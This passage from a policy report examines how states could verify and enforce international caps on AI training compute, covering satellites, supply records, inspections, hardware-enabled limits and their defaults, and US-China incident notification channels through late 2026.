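Supply records are especially useful because many are kept outside the monitored state. If China ended its cooperation, Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch companies could still report what they had sold there. This favours the United States, because most important suppliers are there or in places friendly to it. China would have no similar source on American chips. Treaty drafters could reduce the imbalance by having suppliers report to a neutral secretariat, under a separate agreement that outlasts the compute cap. Even then, the records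 would not cover chips that a state made in its own factories with its own equipment.

### Inspectors and insiders

On-site inspection is the most familiar method. Inspectors receive a list of serial numbers before the visit, check a random sample of chips against it, and investigate any that are missing. The sample can be small. If 5% of the listed chips were missing, checking 60 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as possible now, although it takes a lot of labour and shows only what is there on the day.

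Inspectors also need to check that the equipment is real. A 2026 US indictment, described by Avellar and Grunewald, accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly deceived inspectors with non-working replica servers that carried copied labels and serial numbers. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on and, where possible, authenticate the chips using their secret keys. Video inspections are cheaper, but AI can fake live video. Auditors can make this harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack.

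Experienced inspectors may be hard to replace after a long interruption. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If inspections stopped, an AI inspectorate would probably lose its best people to industry within months.

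Employees can reveal violations that equipment misses. A formal whistleblower programme would show them some of what their employer had declared. It would also have them meet the checkers regularly in person, so that a worried employee could speak up unnoticed. Checkers could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Large projects have many potential sources. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to the first Gemini models. But a secret project would use fewer people and watch them closely, and AI is reducing the number of engineers it would need.

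If cooperation broke down, the meetings and interviews would stop. Foreign governments could still offer employees rewards, protection and secure ways to make contact, but employees would take a much greater risk by accepting.

### Devices in data centres and features in chips

None of these methods shows directly what a chip is computing. Monitoring devices could do so by comparing the chip's activity with the work its owner declares. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between chips, and power sensors record how hard the chips are working. Checkers can then repeat randomly chosen pieces of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust and see whether they get the same result.

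The remaining step is to account for all the available computing time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data centre has 10,000 chips, giving it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The checkers match 6.9 million of these to declared work, leaving 300,000 unexplained. A chip like the H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so the unexplained hours could hide about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Three such months would exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so small monthly errors matter if a state can add them together.

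A less intrusive option is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not easily combine to train a large model. Inspectors would need to check the cables and cameras but not the owner's code. Better distributed training methods could make the limit less effective.

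Chips could also record their own activity. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved basic software, which can then sign a record of each job. Confidential computing lets a checker run an agreed test on a model without seeing the model. These features offer the clearest view of what a chip does, but they require the most trust in its security. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024. They also estimate that replacing four million H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion. Designers could also make chips block forbidden work, which raises separate questions about who controls that mechanism.

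### What governments could use now

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now or within about a year | Satellites, intelligence, supply records, chip registries, inspections, interviews, whistleblower programmes, tests of released models |
| Partly built | Location checks by signal timing, confidential computing, signed records of what a chip ran |
| Mainly designs | Network taps that can verify a whole workload, complete accounting from power sensors, computer clusters that rival states both trust |

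Recently, location checks have advanced the most. Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have tried a basic version on H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own. They think governments could introduce such checks for exports in about a year. Scher and Thiergart earlier estimated two to four years for an international agreement, partly because they assumed states would attack the system. Scher and Thiergart also expected sensors for chip activity to take one to three years and secure monitoring processors attached to chips to take two to five years. They have low confidence in most of these estimates, which also assume exceptional political support.

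Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists network taps, power monitors and a way to prove that data has been erased among the technologies that some schemes still need. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has an interest in more spending on them, but Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about taps and sensors. An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore have to rely mostly on people, documents and satellites. It could add devices later, but its limits should not depend on those devices arriving on time.

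### Ranking the methods by dependence

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* made an early attempt to sort methods by the access they need, dividing them into national technical means, methods that need the suspected state's approval, and methods that need rules on hardware. Drafters planning for a breakdown should add a category for evidence from third countries, such as supply records, and consider how quickly each kind of information goes out of date.

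The table below lists the methods roughly in order from least to most dependent on the other side. The estimates in its last three columns assume that cooperation ends completely, but without war.

| Method | Who must cooperate | What it reveals | The day after | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Nobody, unless the state interferes | Large data centres and construction | Everything | Nearly everything | Large sites, but not the smaller ones that now matter |
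| National intelligence | Secret sources only | Plans, hidden sites, unreleased models | Existing sources | Fewer sources as security tightens | Depends on finding new sources |
| Tests of released models | The developer, by releasing them | The least that a rival can do | Downloaded copies | Old copies and any new releases | New releases only |
| Chip supply records | Foreign suppliers and their governments | How many chips reached the state | All foreign records | Foreign records, minus smuggling | Little, if the state makes its own chips |
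| Whistleblowers | Employees; the state, for regular meetings | Anything that staff know | Contact from abroad | Occasional reports | Occasional reports |
| Location checks | Chip maker, owner and state | Roughly where each chip is | Last known positions | Doubtful positions | Almost nothing |
| Power records | Utility and state | Large, steady users of electricity | Past records | A list of sites to watch | An outdated list |
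| Inspections and interviews | Owner and state | Number and type of chips; staff accounts | The last report | A starting figure with a growing error | Mostly history |
| Taps, sensors and repeated runs | Owner and state, continuously | Whether chips did the declared work | Past results | Nothing about current work | Nothing about current work |
| Records made by chips | Chip maker, owner and state, continuously | Which code, data and models ran | Past results | Nothing about current work | Nothing about current work |

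Combining several verification methods protects well against cheating by a state that still admits inspectors, but much less well against a state that expels them, because most of the methods need that state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: chip features, network taps, power sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They call the layers largely independent because a trick that defeats one should not defeat the others. But a political decision can stop most of them at once. Only intelligence is likely to survive a rupture largely intact, along with whatever employees still report from inside.

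A newer classification also relies on the monitored state continuing to take part. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Of the methods above, oversight would cover inspectors, interviews and whistleblower programmes, proof would cover repeated training runs and signed records, and infrastructure would cover taps, sensors and chip features. A focus on cooperative methods is reasonable for Shih and colleagues, who aim to widen cooperation between Washington and Beijing, but a fallback plan also needs satellites, intelligence and foreign supply records.

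A treaty can protect some of these outside sources. Arms control agreements have often forbidden states to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment in their data, all in bilateral treaties. A multilateral AI agreement could include both. The ban on concealment might, for example, forbid states to build data centres underground or disguise their cooling equipment. A state could break this rule after a rupture, but existing buildings would be hard to hide.

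Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring as the main method for AI, with inspections in reserve. That makes sense during normal operation, because models change too quickly for occasional visits. But if the monitoring equipment is in the other state's data centres, the main source of information will be the first to be lost when cooperation breaks down. Some of the continuous monitoring should therefore be done at foreign suppliers and from space.

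### How a chip count goes out of date

An invented example shows how fast knowledge of a country's chips can decay. Suppose that inspectors leave when the country has an estimated one million chips, give or take 50,000. Outsiders can't see how many it acquires afterwards, but analysts believe the number is between zero and 40,000 a month. For simplicity, assume that no chips break or leave the country.

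After six months, the lowest possible stock is still 950,000, but the highest is now 1,290,000 (1,050,000 plus six times 40,000). The true figure may therefore be anywhere from 50,000 below the last known figure to 290,000 above it.

| Time since inspectors left | Lowest possible stock | Highest possible stock | Chips needed for a task that first took 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950,000 | 1,050,000 | 10,000 |
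| Six months | 950,000 | 1,290,000 | About 5,800 |
| Two years | 950,000 | 2,010,000 | About 1,100 |

The unseen inflow of new chips soon matters more than the error in the first count. If inspectors had made the first count twice as accurate, the highest possible total after six months would fall only from 1,290,000 to 1,265,000. If they had instead used foreign suppliers' records to halve the upper estimate of the inflow, the total would fall to 1,170,000. As long as the first count is reasonably good, a drafter with a limited budget should spend more on tracking new chips than on improving that count.

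Intelligence can also narrow the range, but the resulting estimate of the inflow may be too low. Analysts who didn't know about a secret chip factory would set the maximum too low, making the table look too reassuring. The agreement should therefore require states to declare their chip factories and purchases of chip-making equipment while cooperation lasts. Chip factories are larger than the clusters their chips could fill, so outsiders have a better chance of watching them later.

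The last column of the table applies the threefold yearly fall in compute needs. After two years, one million chips could do in the same time what nine million could have done at the start, so even a perfect chip count would be much less informative about what the country could build.

Progress in training methods also weakens satellite monitoring. Satellites can reliably detect clusters down to about 10,000 chips. After two years, a cluster one-ninth that size could produce the same model and would look like part of an ordinary commercial building. Newer chips make the problem worse because they do more work with less electricity. Training methods could also improve faster if AI takes over more AI research.

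Even on the first day, a chip count cannot enforce a low training cap, because the original margin of 50,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours at the rate of computing used above. A count is more useful for detecting a country's large-scale buildup of computing power. After a rupture, the parties could use it for this and rely on intelligence to detect individual training runs.

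Inspectors trying to restore a chip count after a long gap would face the same problem the IAEA had with Iran's centrifuges. The fallback duty to preserve records would help. While the agreement is working, each data centre could regularly give the other side a digital fingerprint of its records, a short code that reveals nothing about their contents but changes if anyone alters them. After a restart, inspectors could use these fingerprints to check whether anyone had altered the old records. They would still have to look for chips that never appeared in the records.

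### Proving compliance without exposing the state

More access during good relations would improve every starting figure, but governments have a good reason to limit it. The information that a rival needs to judge whether a state is complying may also expose weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarises work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that uses this problem to explain why arms control is rare.

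However willing the diplomats are, an inspection agreement is possible only if the access needed to reveal a serious violation is no more than the monitored state can safely allow. This condition is hardest to meet where satellite images don't show enough and where forbidden and permitted work take place in the same building. Missile silos are easier to monitor because they are large, fixed and used for little else, whereas a biological laboratory may make vaccines or weapons with the same equipment.

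Data centres fall between the two. They are large and visible, but one cluster may serve a company's customers, its researchers and the armed forces. Detailed monitoring could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

Some information is much less dangerous to share than the rest. Baker and colleagues consider lists of who owns chips less sensitive than records of how the chips are used, which may contain a developer's code and model weights. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though each could have aimed missiles at them. Governments that once accepted that risk should also find it acceptable to share a list of data centres.

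A breakdown in cooperation makes the trade-off worse, because the monitoring state loses its assurance within weeks or months but keeps everything it has learned about the other side. Daley adds that governments may later analyse stored data with much better AI and extract facts that neither side noticed when they exchanged it. Negotiators should therefore judge each disclosure by what a hostile government could do with it several years later.

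One solution is for the two sides to build a secure computer cluster that takes in a developer's records, runs an agreed test and releases only a "yes" or "no". In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is optimistic that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. There is interest in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong favours tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs that do not reveal a model's weights or data. A state could publish some proofs on its own initiative.

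Such tools would make *s* larger, because a state can safely allow more checking when less information leaves the building. Daley doubts that they can remove the problem. Even a series of "yes" answers may show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and an intelligence agency can combine those answers with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. Nobody has shown that the method would protect secrets from a capable government. Better analysis can also frighten the monitored state into disclosing less, which leaves the other side less certain and makes it ask for more information.

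The level of detail the parties collect should depend on the type of information. Chip totals and site locations are fairly safe to reveal and remain useful after cooperation breaks down, so the parties should exchange them in full. The contents of training runs are dangerous to reveal and soon out of date, so those records should stay in the country that made them, and only test results should leave.

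### How much uncertainty is tolerable

No combination of these methods will give complete certainty, so the parties have to decide how much doubt they can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven.

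Daley argues that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt and foreign access a government could accept, rather than results from seismology. Suppose that 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have about a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have about a 55% chance. Whether 28% is enough depends on how much damage five secret tests would do and how much a government would fear being caught. Seismologists could improve the odds by picking out the tremors most likely to be tests, but they could not say what odds were good enough.

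Besides the number, the two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection.

Opponents of a test ban also used real technical doubts to argue against it. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical that would be. Opponents emphasised the conditions in which cheating would be easiest, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. The same argument is likely to arise over hidden AI clusters. Anyone who wants to block an agreement can describe a smaller cluster, a better disguise or a more efficient training method, and ask for more inspections than the other side will allow.

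A draft agreement can limit this argument by stating what the checks must achieve. For example, it could require an 80% chance of discovering an undeclared cluster of 20,000 chips within 90 days. Negotiators could dispute the three numbers openly, and engineers could test whether a proposed set of methods meets them. For the nuclear test ban, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of its monitoring system. Negotiators working on AI do not have that long, but American and Chinese specialists could begin joint trials before their governments agree on any limits.

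The draft should also set a second, lower verification standard for the period after cooperation breaks down. With only satellites, intelligence and foreign supply records, the parties might hope to detect a cluster of 100,000 chips within a year. If they have accepted that standard in advance, a government that can no longer rule out a smaller violation has less excuse to treat its uncertainty as proof of cheating. If they cannot accept it, they should reconsider the compute cap itself, because the cap would be unlikely to last long after the inspectors left.

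## Deciding what hardware limits do when cooperation stops

Satellites and supply records may show that a rival has broken a compute cap, but they can't prevent it. Some researchers want to build the cap into the chips so that it could hold after inspectors leave. Governments would then have to decide in advance what the chips should do if cooperation stopped.

### How the hardware would work

Onni Aarne and James Petrie describe such a system in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (June 2025). Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose the basic device in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview in the same series.

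1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor.
2. The guarantee processor keeps signed records of the AI chip's work. Processors in many machines can combine their records, so a developer could prove that a model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train without revealing the exact figure or the code.
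3. If the parties want enforcement as well as proof, they load a set of rules. The processor then blocks any operation that would take a training run over the limit.
4. The rules change only when every "approver" has signed the update with its own cryptographic key. The approvers would be a few major states or blocs.
5. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months. If the owner hasn't installed a new version by then, the chip locks down or falls back on a short list of permanently allowed uses.
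6. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also disable the AI chip for good.

The expiry date prevents owners from avoiding a stricter rule by never installing it. But if the approvers couldn't agree on the next version, every controlled chip would stop. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version.

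This works badly with only two approvers. If the United States and China were the only ones, a majority would mean both, and either could stop every controlled chip in both countries by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, either country could keep the old rules in force indefinitely, or agree to a stricter version and then secretly extend the looser one for some of its own chips. Chips could report which version they were running, but a government could claim that any that did not report had been lost in transit.

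### What engineers had built by late 2026

As of late 2026, there was no sign that anyone had built the complete system. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed guarantee processors and built-in off-switches as plausible ideas without working prototypes. It gave a lower rating, speculative, to joint approval of training runs by several governments. Its open questions included what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond, which is the situation a breakdown in cooperation would create.

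Some of the technology needed for hardware limits exists. In early 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing didn't work across several AI chips. VentureBeat reports that a system Nvidia announced in 2026 extends it to a rack of 72 chips. Confidential computing protects customers' data but doesn't enforce a training limit.

Location tracking is also closer to practical use than enforcement. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him they could do the tracking that the proposed Chip Security Act would require. Nvidia did not confirm this, and its industry association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". In mid-November 2026, the Act was still only a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

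*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chips with built-in enforcement would displace older ones in frontier AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. If work started in December 2026, that would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding enforcement devices to existing chips could be faster. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of this in under two years if someone made the effort. Hardware limits in an agreement drafted today would therefore probably apply in the 2030s.

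### Three possible defaults

After a rupture, the hardware can drop its limits, keep the last agreed limits, or stop working until the parties renew permission.

If the limits end when cooperation stops, owners regain full use of their chips and civilian users lose nothing. The state with the most controlled chips gains the most computing power for large training runs. A state that planned the break also gains, because it can have a forbidden run ready to start that day. This default rewards leaving first about as much as an agreement with no enforcement would.

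If the limits stay, a state that leaves can still do ordinary work on its controlled chips but can't use them for a forbidden training run, so it gains only what it can do with uncontrolled chips. A state that put the limiting hardware on nearly all its chips loses most, since its rival may have kept more uncontrolled ones. Frozen limits also become outdated as training methods improve. The approvers could sign a schedule of lower caps in advance, but they couldn't sign a fix for a security flaw that nobody had found yet.

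The third default relies on permissions that expire. Petrie and colleagues explain that this is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because an owner could block an order to shut down. A country that depends on controlled chips would lose a great deal by leaving the agreement. But a country with plenty of uncontrolled chips could threaten to withhold its signature unless the others made concessions. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips and could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign. Hospitals and businesses would also lose computing power in a dispute they had no part in.

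### Two states with unequal chips

An invented example shows how the default changes which state is tempted to leave. State A has 1,000,000 AI chips, 900,000 of which contain the enforcement hardware. State B has 500,000, of which 300,000 contain it. All the chips are equally fast, and the hardware works as intended.

| Default after the rupture | Chips free for a forbidden run: A | Chips free for a forbidden run: B | Chips still doing ordinary work: A | Chips still doing ordinary work: B |
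|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits drop | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Last limits stay | 100,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Controlled chips stop | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

If the limits end, A can use twice as many chips as B for a forbidden run, which gives A more reason to cause a breakdown in cooperation. If the limits stay, B can use twice as many as A. If the controlled chips stop working, B keeps that advantage, and A loses 90% of its computing power while B loses 60%. B could therefore bargain by threatening a shutdown.

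The parties could fix most of this before signing. If B added the hardware to 150,000 more chips, it would have 50,000 uncontrolled chips and A would have 100,000. Their total stocks have the same two-to-one ratio, so a breakdown in cooperation wouldn't change the balance under any of the defaults. Negotiators should therefore pay more attention to how many chips each side leaves uncontrolled than to how many it converts. This fix fails if B has hidden another 150,000 chips.

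New chip production also affects how much a party gains by leaving. Suppose B keeps its 200,000 uncontrolled chips, the limits stay in place after the rupture, and A can make 25,000 chips a month without the limiting hardware. A would catch up in four months, so B would gain most by leaving if it could finish a decisive training run before then.

### Does enforcement make an agreement more stable?

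Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple model of two rival states. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning an AI race is worth *W*. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both. If *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first state to leave would win an otherwise safe race, then leaving first is worth:

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q*

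A state does better by staying when this is below 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, leaving is better only when *q* is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, that threshold falls to about 56%.

The paper also mistakenly states that cooperation is stable for any *q* if *p* is greater than 1/*W*. Its own formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*W*. If winning were worth 4, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed 75%, rather than 25%, for cooperation to be stable for any *q*. The mistake makes an agreement look more stable than it is when the prize is large.

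Verification and enforcement affect *q* differently. If an agreement provides only for verification, every chip can still do forbidden work. A state can leave and start a large run within hours, which could set off a sudden race. But its rival can respond just as quickly, so the first to leave may gain little. Enforcement slows the state that leaves, unless that state has found a flaw that unlocks many devices at once. In that case its rival's chips remain locked, and the state that left could build up a long lead.

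For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think agreements that only verify would probably be more stable overall, unless a short burst of forbidden computing could bring a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe before anyone could respond. With monitoring close to real time, they did not consider this particularly plausible in 2025.

Their conclusion is less convincing after a rupture, because the model assumes that a state considering whether to leave expects its rival to stay. Suppose winning is worth 1.5, the risk of catastrophe is 10% and *q* is 70%. Leaving first is then worth about 0.95, so a state that trusts its rival should stay. But if the rival leaves first, the state that stayed gets only about 0.41. It therefore does better by leaving first if it thinks the chance that its rival is about to leave is more than about 9%. If *q* were 55%, that threshold would rise to about 66%. Even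 a modest cut in the first mover's advantage therefore makes an agreement much more likely to survive suspicion.

Political disputes create this kind of suspicion. Russia stopped sending data under New START while promising to keep to the treaty's ceilings. If a state stopped sending AI training records, its rival couldn't tell whether it was protesting or hiding a training run. If neither side's chips were restricted, the rival might start its own run to be safe. If hardware limits stayed in force, the rival would have a reason to wait, because the cap should still apply to the other side's controlled chips.

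That reason weakens over time because the rival also has to trust the locks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that a government with specialised laboratories could defeat individual chips, but that defeating thousands one by one would be impractical. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture would be more serious because it could affect a whole generation of chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors visit data centres to look for tampering, but a rupture would end those visits. Enforcement hardware is therefore more useful for delaying a race by some months than for preventing one indefinitely.

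### Foreign control and civilian users

Governments have good reason to fear that another country could switch off their computers. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop exported chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed. By contrast, the draft Chip Security Act prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. But a later law could remove that protection, and a foreign government would have little say in it.

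One response is to share control of the off-switch. A chip could accept a licence from any one of several states, so it would shut down only if all of them refused. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and that the device lock down if the two processors disagree. This would stop one bloc from secretly permitting forbidden work, but would raise the extra cost from perhaps 5% to 10%. A bloc could also still sabotage a rival's chips by deliberately making its own processor disagree. Sharing control reduces the danger, but only hardware that verifies without enforcing would remove the off-switch altogether.

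The harm to civilian users is easier to limit. Petrie and colleagues propose permanent permissions for clusters too small to be dangerous and for specific jobs that the authorities have approved, such as running a particular AI model with its safeguards in place. Most chips that serve customers might then never need a licence. But nobody could reliably force owners to install corrections, and a model that looked safe when the authorities approved it might turn out to be dangerous. Aarne and Petrie also think the permissions would be very hard to build into early versions.

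### Older and domestically made chips

No complete system is in production, so almost every AI chip would be uncontrolled when an agreement began. Aarne and Petrie would count the existing chips, add the hardware to some of them and inspect the rest to prevent anyone from assembling large clusters. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, because intelligence agencies would likely notice a state or large company collecting enough of them to matter.

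Older chips also lose importance as newer ones arrive. Petrie and Aarne cite data suggesting that a generation stops being useful for frontier work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. That depends on the total stock of computing power growing rapidly. An agreement that slowed this growth would keep older, uncontrolled chips important for longer.

A state with its own chip factories could also leave gradually by making chips without the hardware. Its rivals would probably have advance warning. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that frontier AI chip factories are currently too large and complex to keep secret. Known factories could still switch to uncontrolled chips after inspectors left, so the parties should expect the hardware to become less effective each year after a breakdown.

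### A default with an end date

A sensible compromise would keep the cap on large training runs for a fixed period and let ordinary work continue throughout. Petrie and colleagues describe a suitable tool, a "binding commitment" that an owner places on its chips for a set time and can't cancel. The parties could make 12-month commitments and renew them every three months. If one side missed a renewal, its limits would last another nine months, giving the other side time to negotiate or prepare.

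Nine months could be too long if a country outside the agreement was building quickly, because Finke thought members should be able to leave in four months. Parties that expected such a rival would need shorter commitments.

The end date could itself start a race, so the limits should end in stages. In the example, A and B could each release a quarter of their controlled chips every three months after the commitments expired. After the first release, A would have 325,000 chips free for large runs and B would have 275,000. Without stages, all 1,200,000 controlled chips would be released on the same day.

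## Building notification and incident channels that keep working

A notification agreement commits a state to telling another about certain events, such as missile tests or serious AI incidents, but doesn't stop it from doing anything. This places almost no burden on the state, unlike a compute cap, which constrains it every day the cap stays in force. Two governments that have abandoned every limit on their weapons may still want these messages, because each would rather explain an alarming event than leave the other to guess what it means.

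### What the launch and exercise agreements require

Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union, now Russia, give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. They send the planned date, launch area and impact area through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are offices in Washington and Moscow. A 1989 agreement adds at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year.

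Launch notices are easy to keep up. The sender chooses the launch date, so it can prepare the message in advance. The receiver's satellites will detect the launch, so the receiver would soon discover a missing or false notice.

According to Russia, the launch notices continued after New START ended. The 1989 agreement on exercise notices is weaker evidence that notifications survive a breakdown in cooperation, because the only source on those notices is a 2023 US State Department statement about American conduct.

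AI incidents are unplanned, and the government responsible may learn of one late. The other government may have no independent way to detect it. As with missile launches, though, the government sending the notification has an interest in not having an accident mistaken for an attack.

Even China, which rejects limits on its nuclear forces, has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009. In July 2024 it halted nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. That September it still told the United States in advance about an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific, although no treaty required it to.

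### Channels that lasted and channels that closed

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every 1 January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack those facilities. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. India had already suspended the treaty that divides the Indus rivers between them. They still exchanged the lists on 1 January 2026.

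American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998. China cancelled these talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024.

Direct lines between the American and Chinese governments have a worse record. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate line between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. China did not use it during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan or during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

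North and South Korea used to call each other twice a day. North Korea cut the lines in June 2020, restored them in July 2021 and stopped answering two weeks later because of American and South Korean military exercises. It answered again that October, then went silent in April 2023. South Korean callers were still getting no reply in 2025.

| Channel | What it carries | Source of strain | What happened |
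|---|---|---|---|
| US-Russian launch notices | A message before each launch | War in Ukraine; end of New START | Still running in August 2026, according to Russia |
| India-Pakistan lists | One list a year from each side | Fighting in May 2025 | Exchange went ahead in January 2026 |
| US-China maritime talks | Meetings between officers | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Stopped for 20 months, then resumed |
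| US-China nuclear talks | Meetings between diplomats | Arms sales to Taiwan | Halted in July 2024 after one round |
| US-China hotlines | Calls in an emergency | Crises in 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023 | Unanswered or unused |
| Inter-Korean lines | Routine calls twice a day | Leaflets and military exercises | Cut and restored twice, then silent from April 2023 |

The channels that lasted carry short, standard messages that officials can send without a meeting. Cancelling a meeting is a convenient way for a government to protest, because it makes news and does the government little immediate harm. Withholding a list of reactors would attract less attention. The agreements behind these channels also specify what each side must send and when, so ministers don't have to approve each exchange.

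The inter-Korean lines are the main counterexample. They carried routine calls between junior officials, and North Korea cut them as a signal to Seoul. India and Pakistan are a different kind of exception. Their senior operations officers arranged the ceasefire of 10 May 2025 over a military hotline, so a live call between enemies can work during fighting if both sides want the fighting to stop.

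China and North Korea closed nearly all the channels that failed, so the pattern may have more to do with how those two governments show displeasure than with the channels' design. The best evidence that design matters is that in 2024 China stopped a set of talks but still sent a launch notice two months later, though this was a single notice that China chose to send.

### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

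Before 2026, the United States and China had held one official meeting on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the American delegation included technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade and politics. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the channel's reliance on diplomats and White House aides instead of institutions with technical skill and authority over AI models.

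Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* recounts that China's foreign ministry afterwards announced that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI, and that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks could begin within four to eight weeks. The talks took longer to begin. On 20 September, after meeting Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work, Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

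Xi's state visit to Washington followed later that week. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and will hold their next exchange in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes the American text, which uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", for the subject and commits to an exchange "by November 2026".

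In New York on 10 November, Bessent said that either country would be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). His September description had covered any AI incident with consequences for national security. If criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack an American hospital, the November wording would make China responsible for the alert, even if nobody in China knew about the attack.

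Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI security risks and said that AI must remain under human control. The next day Bessent called the agreement on human involvement in military decisions a major achievement of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions the incident channel. Trump also opposed global AI rules at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

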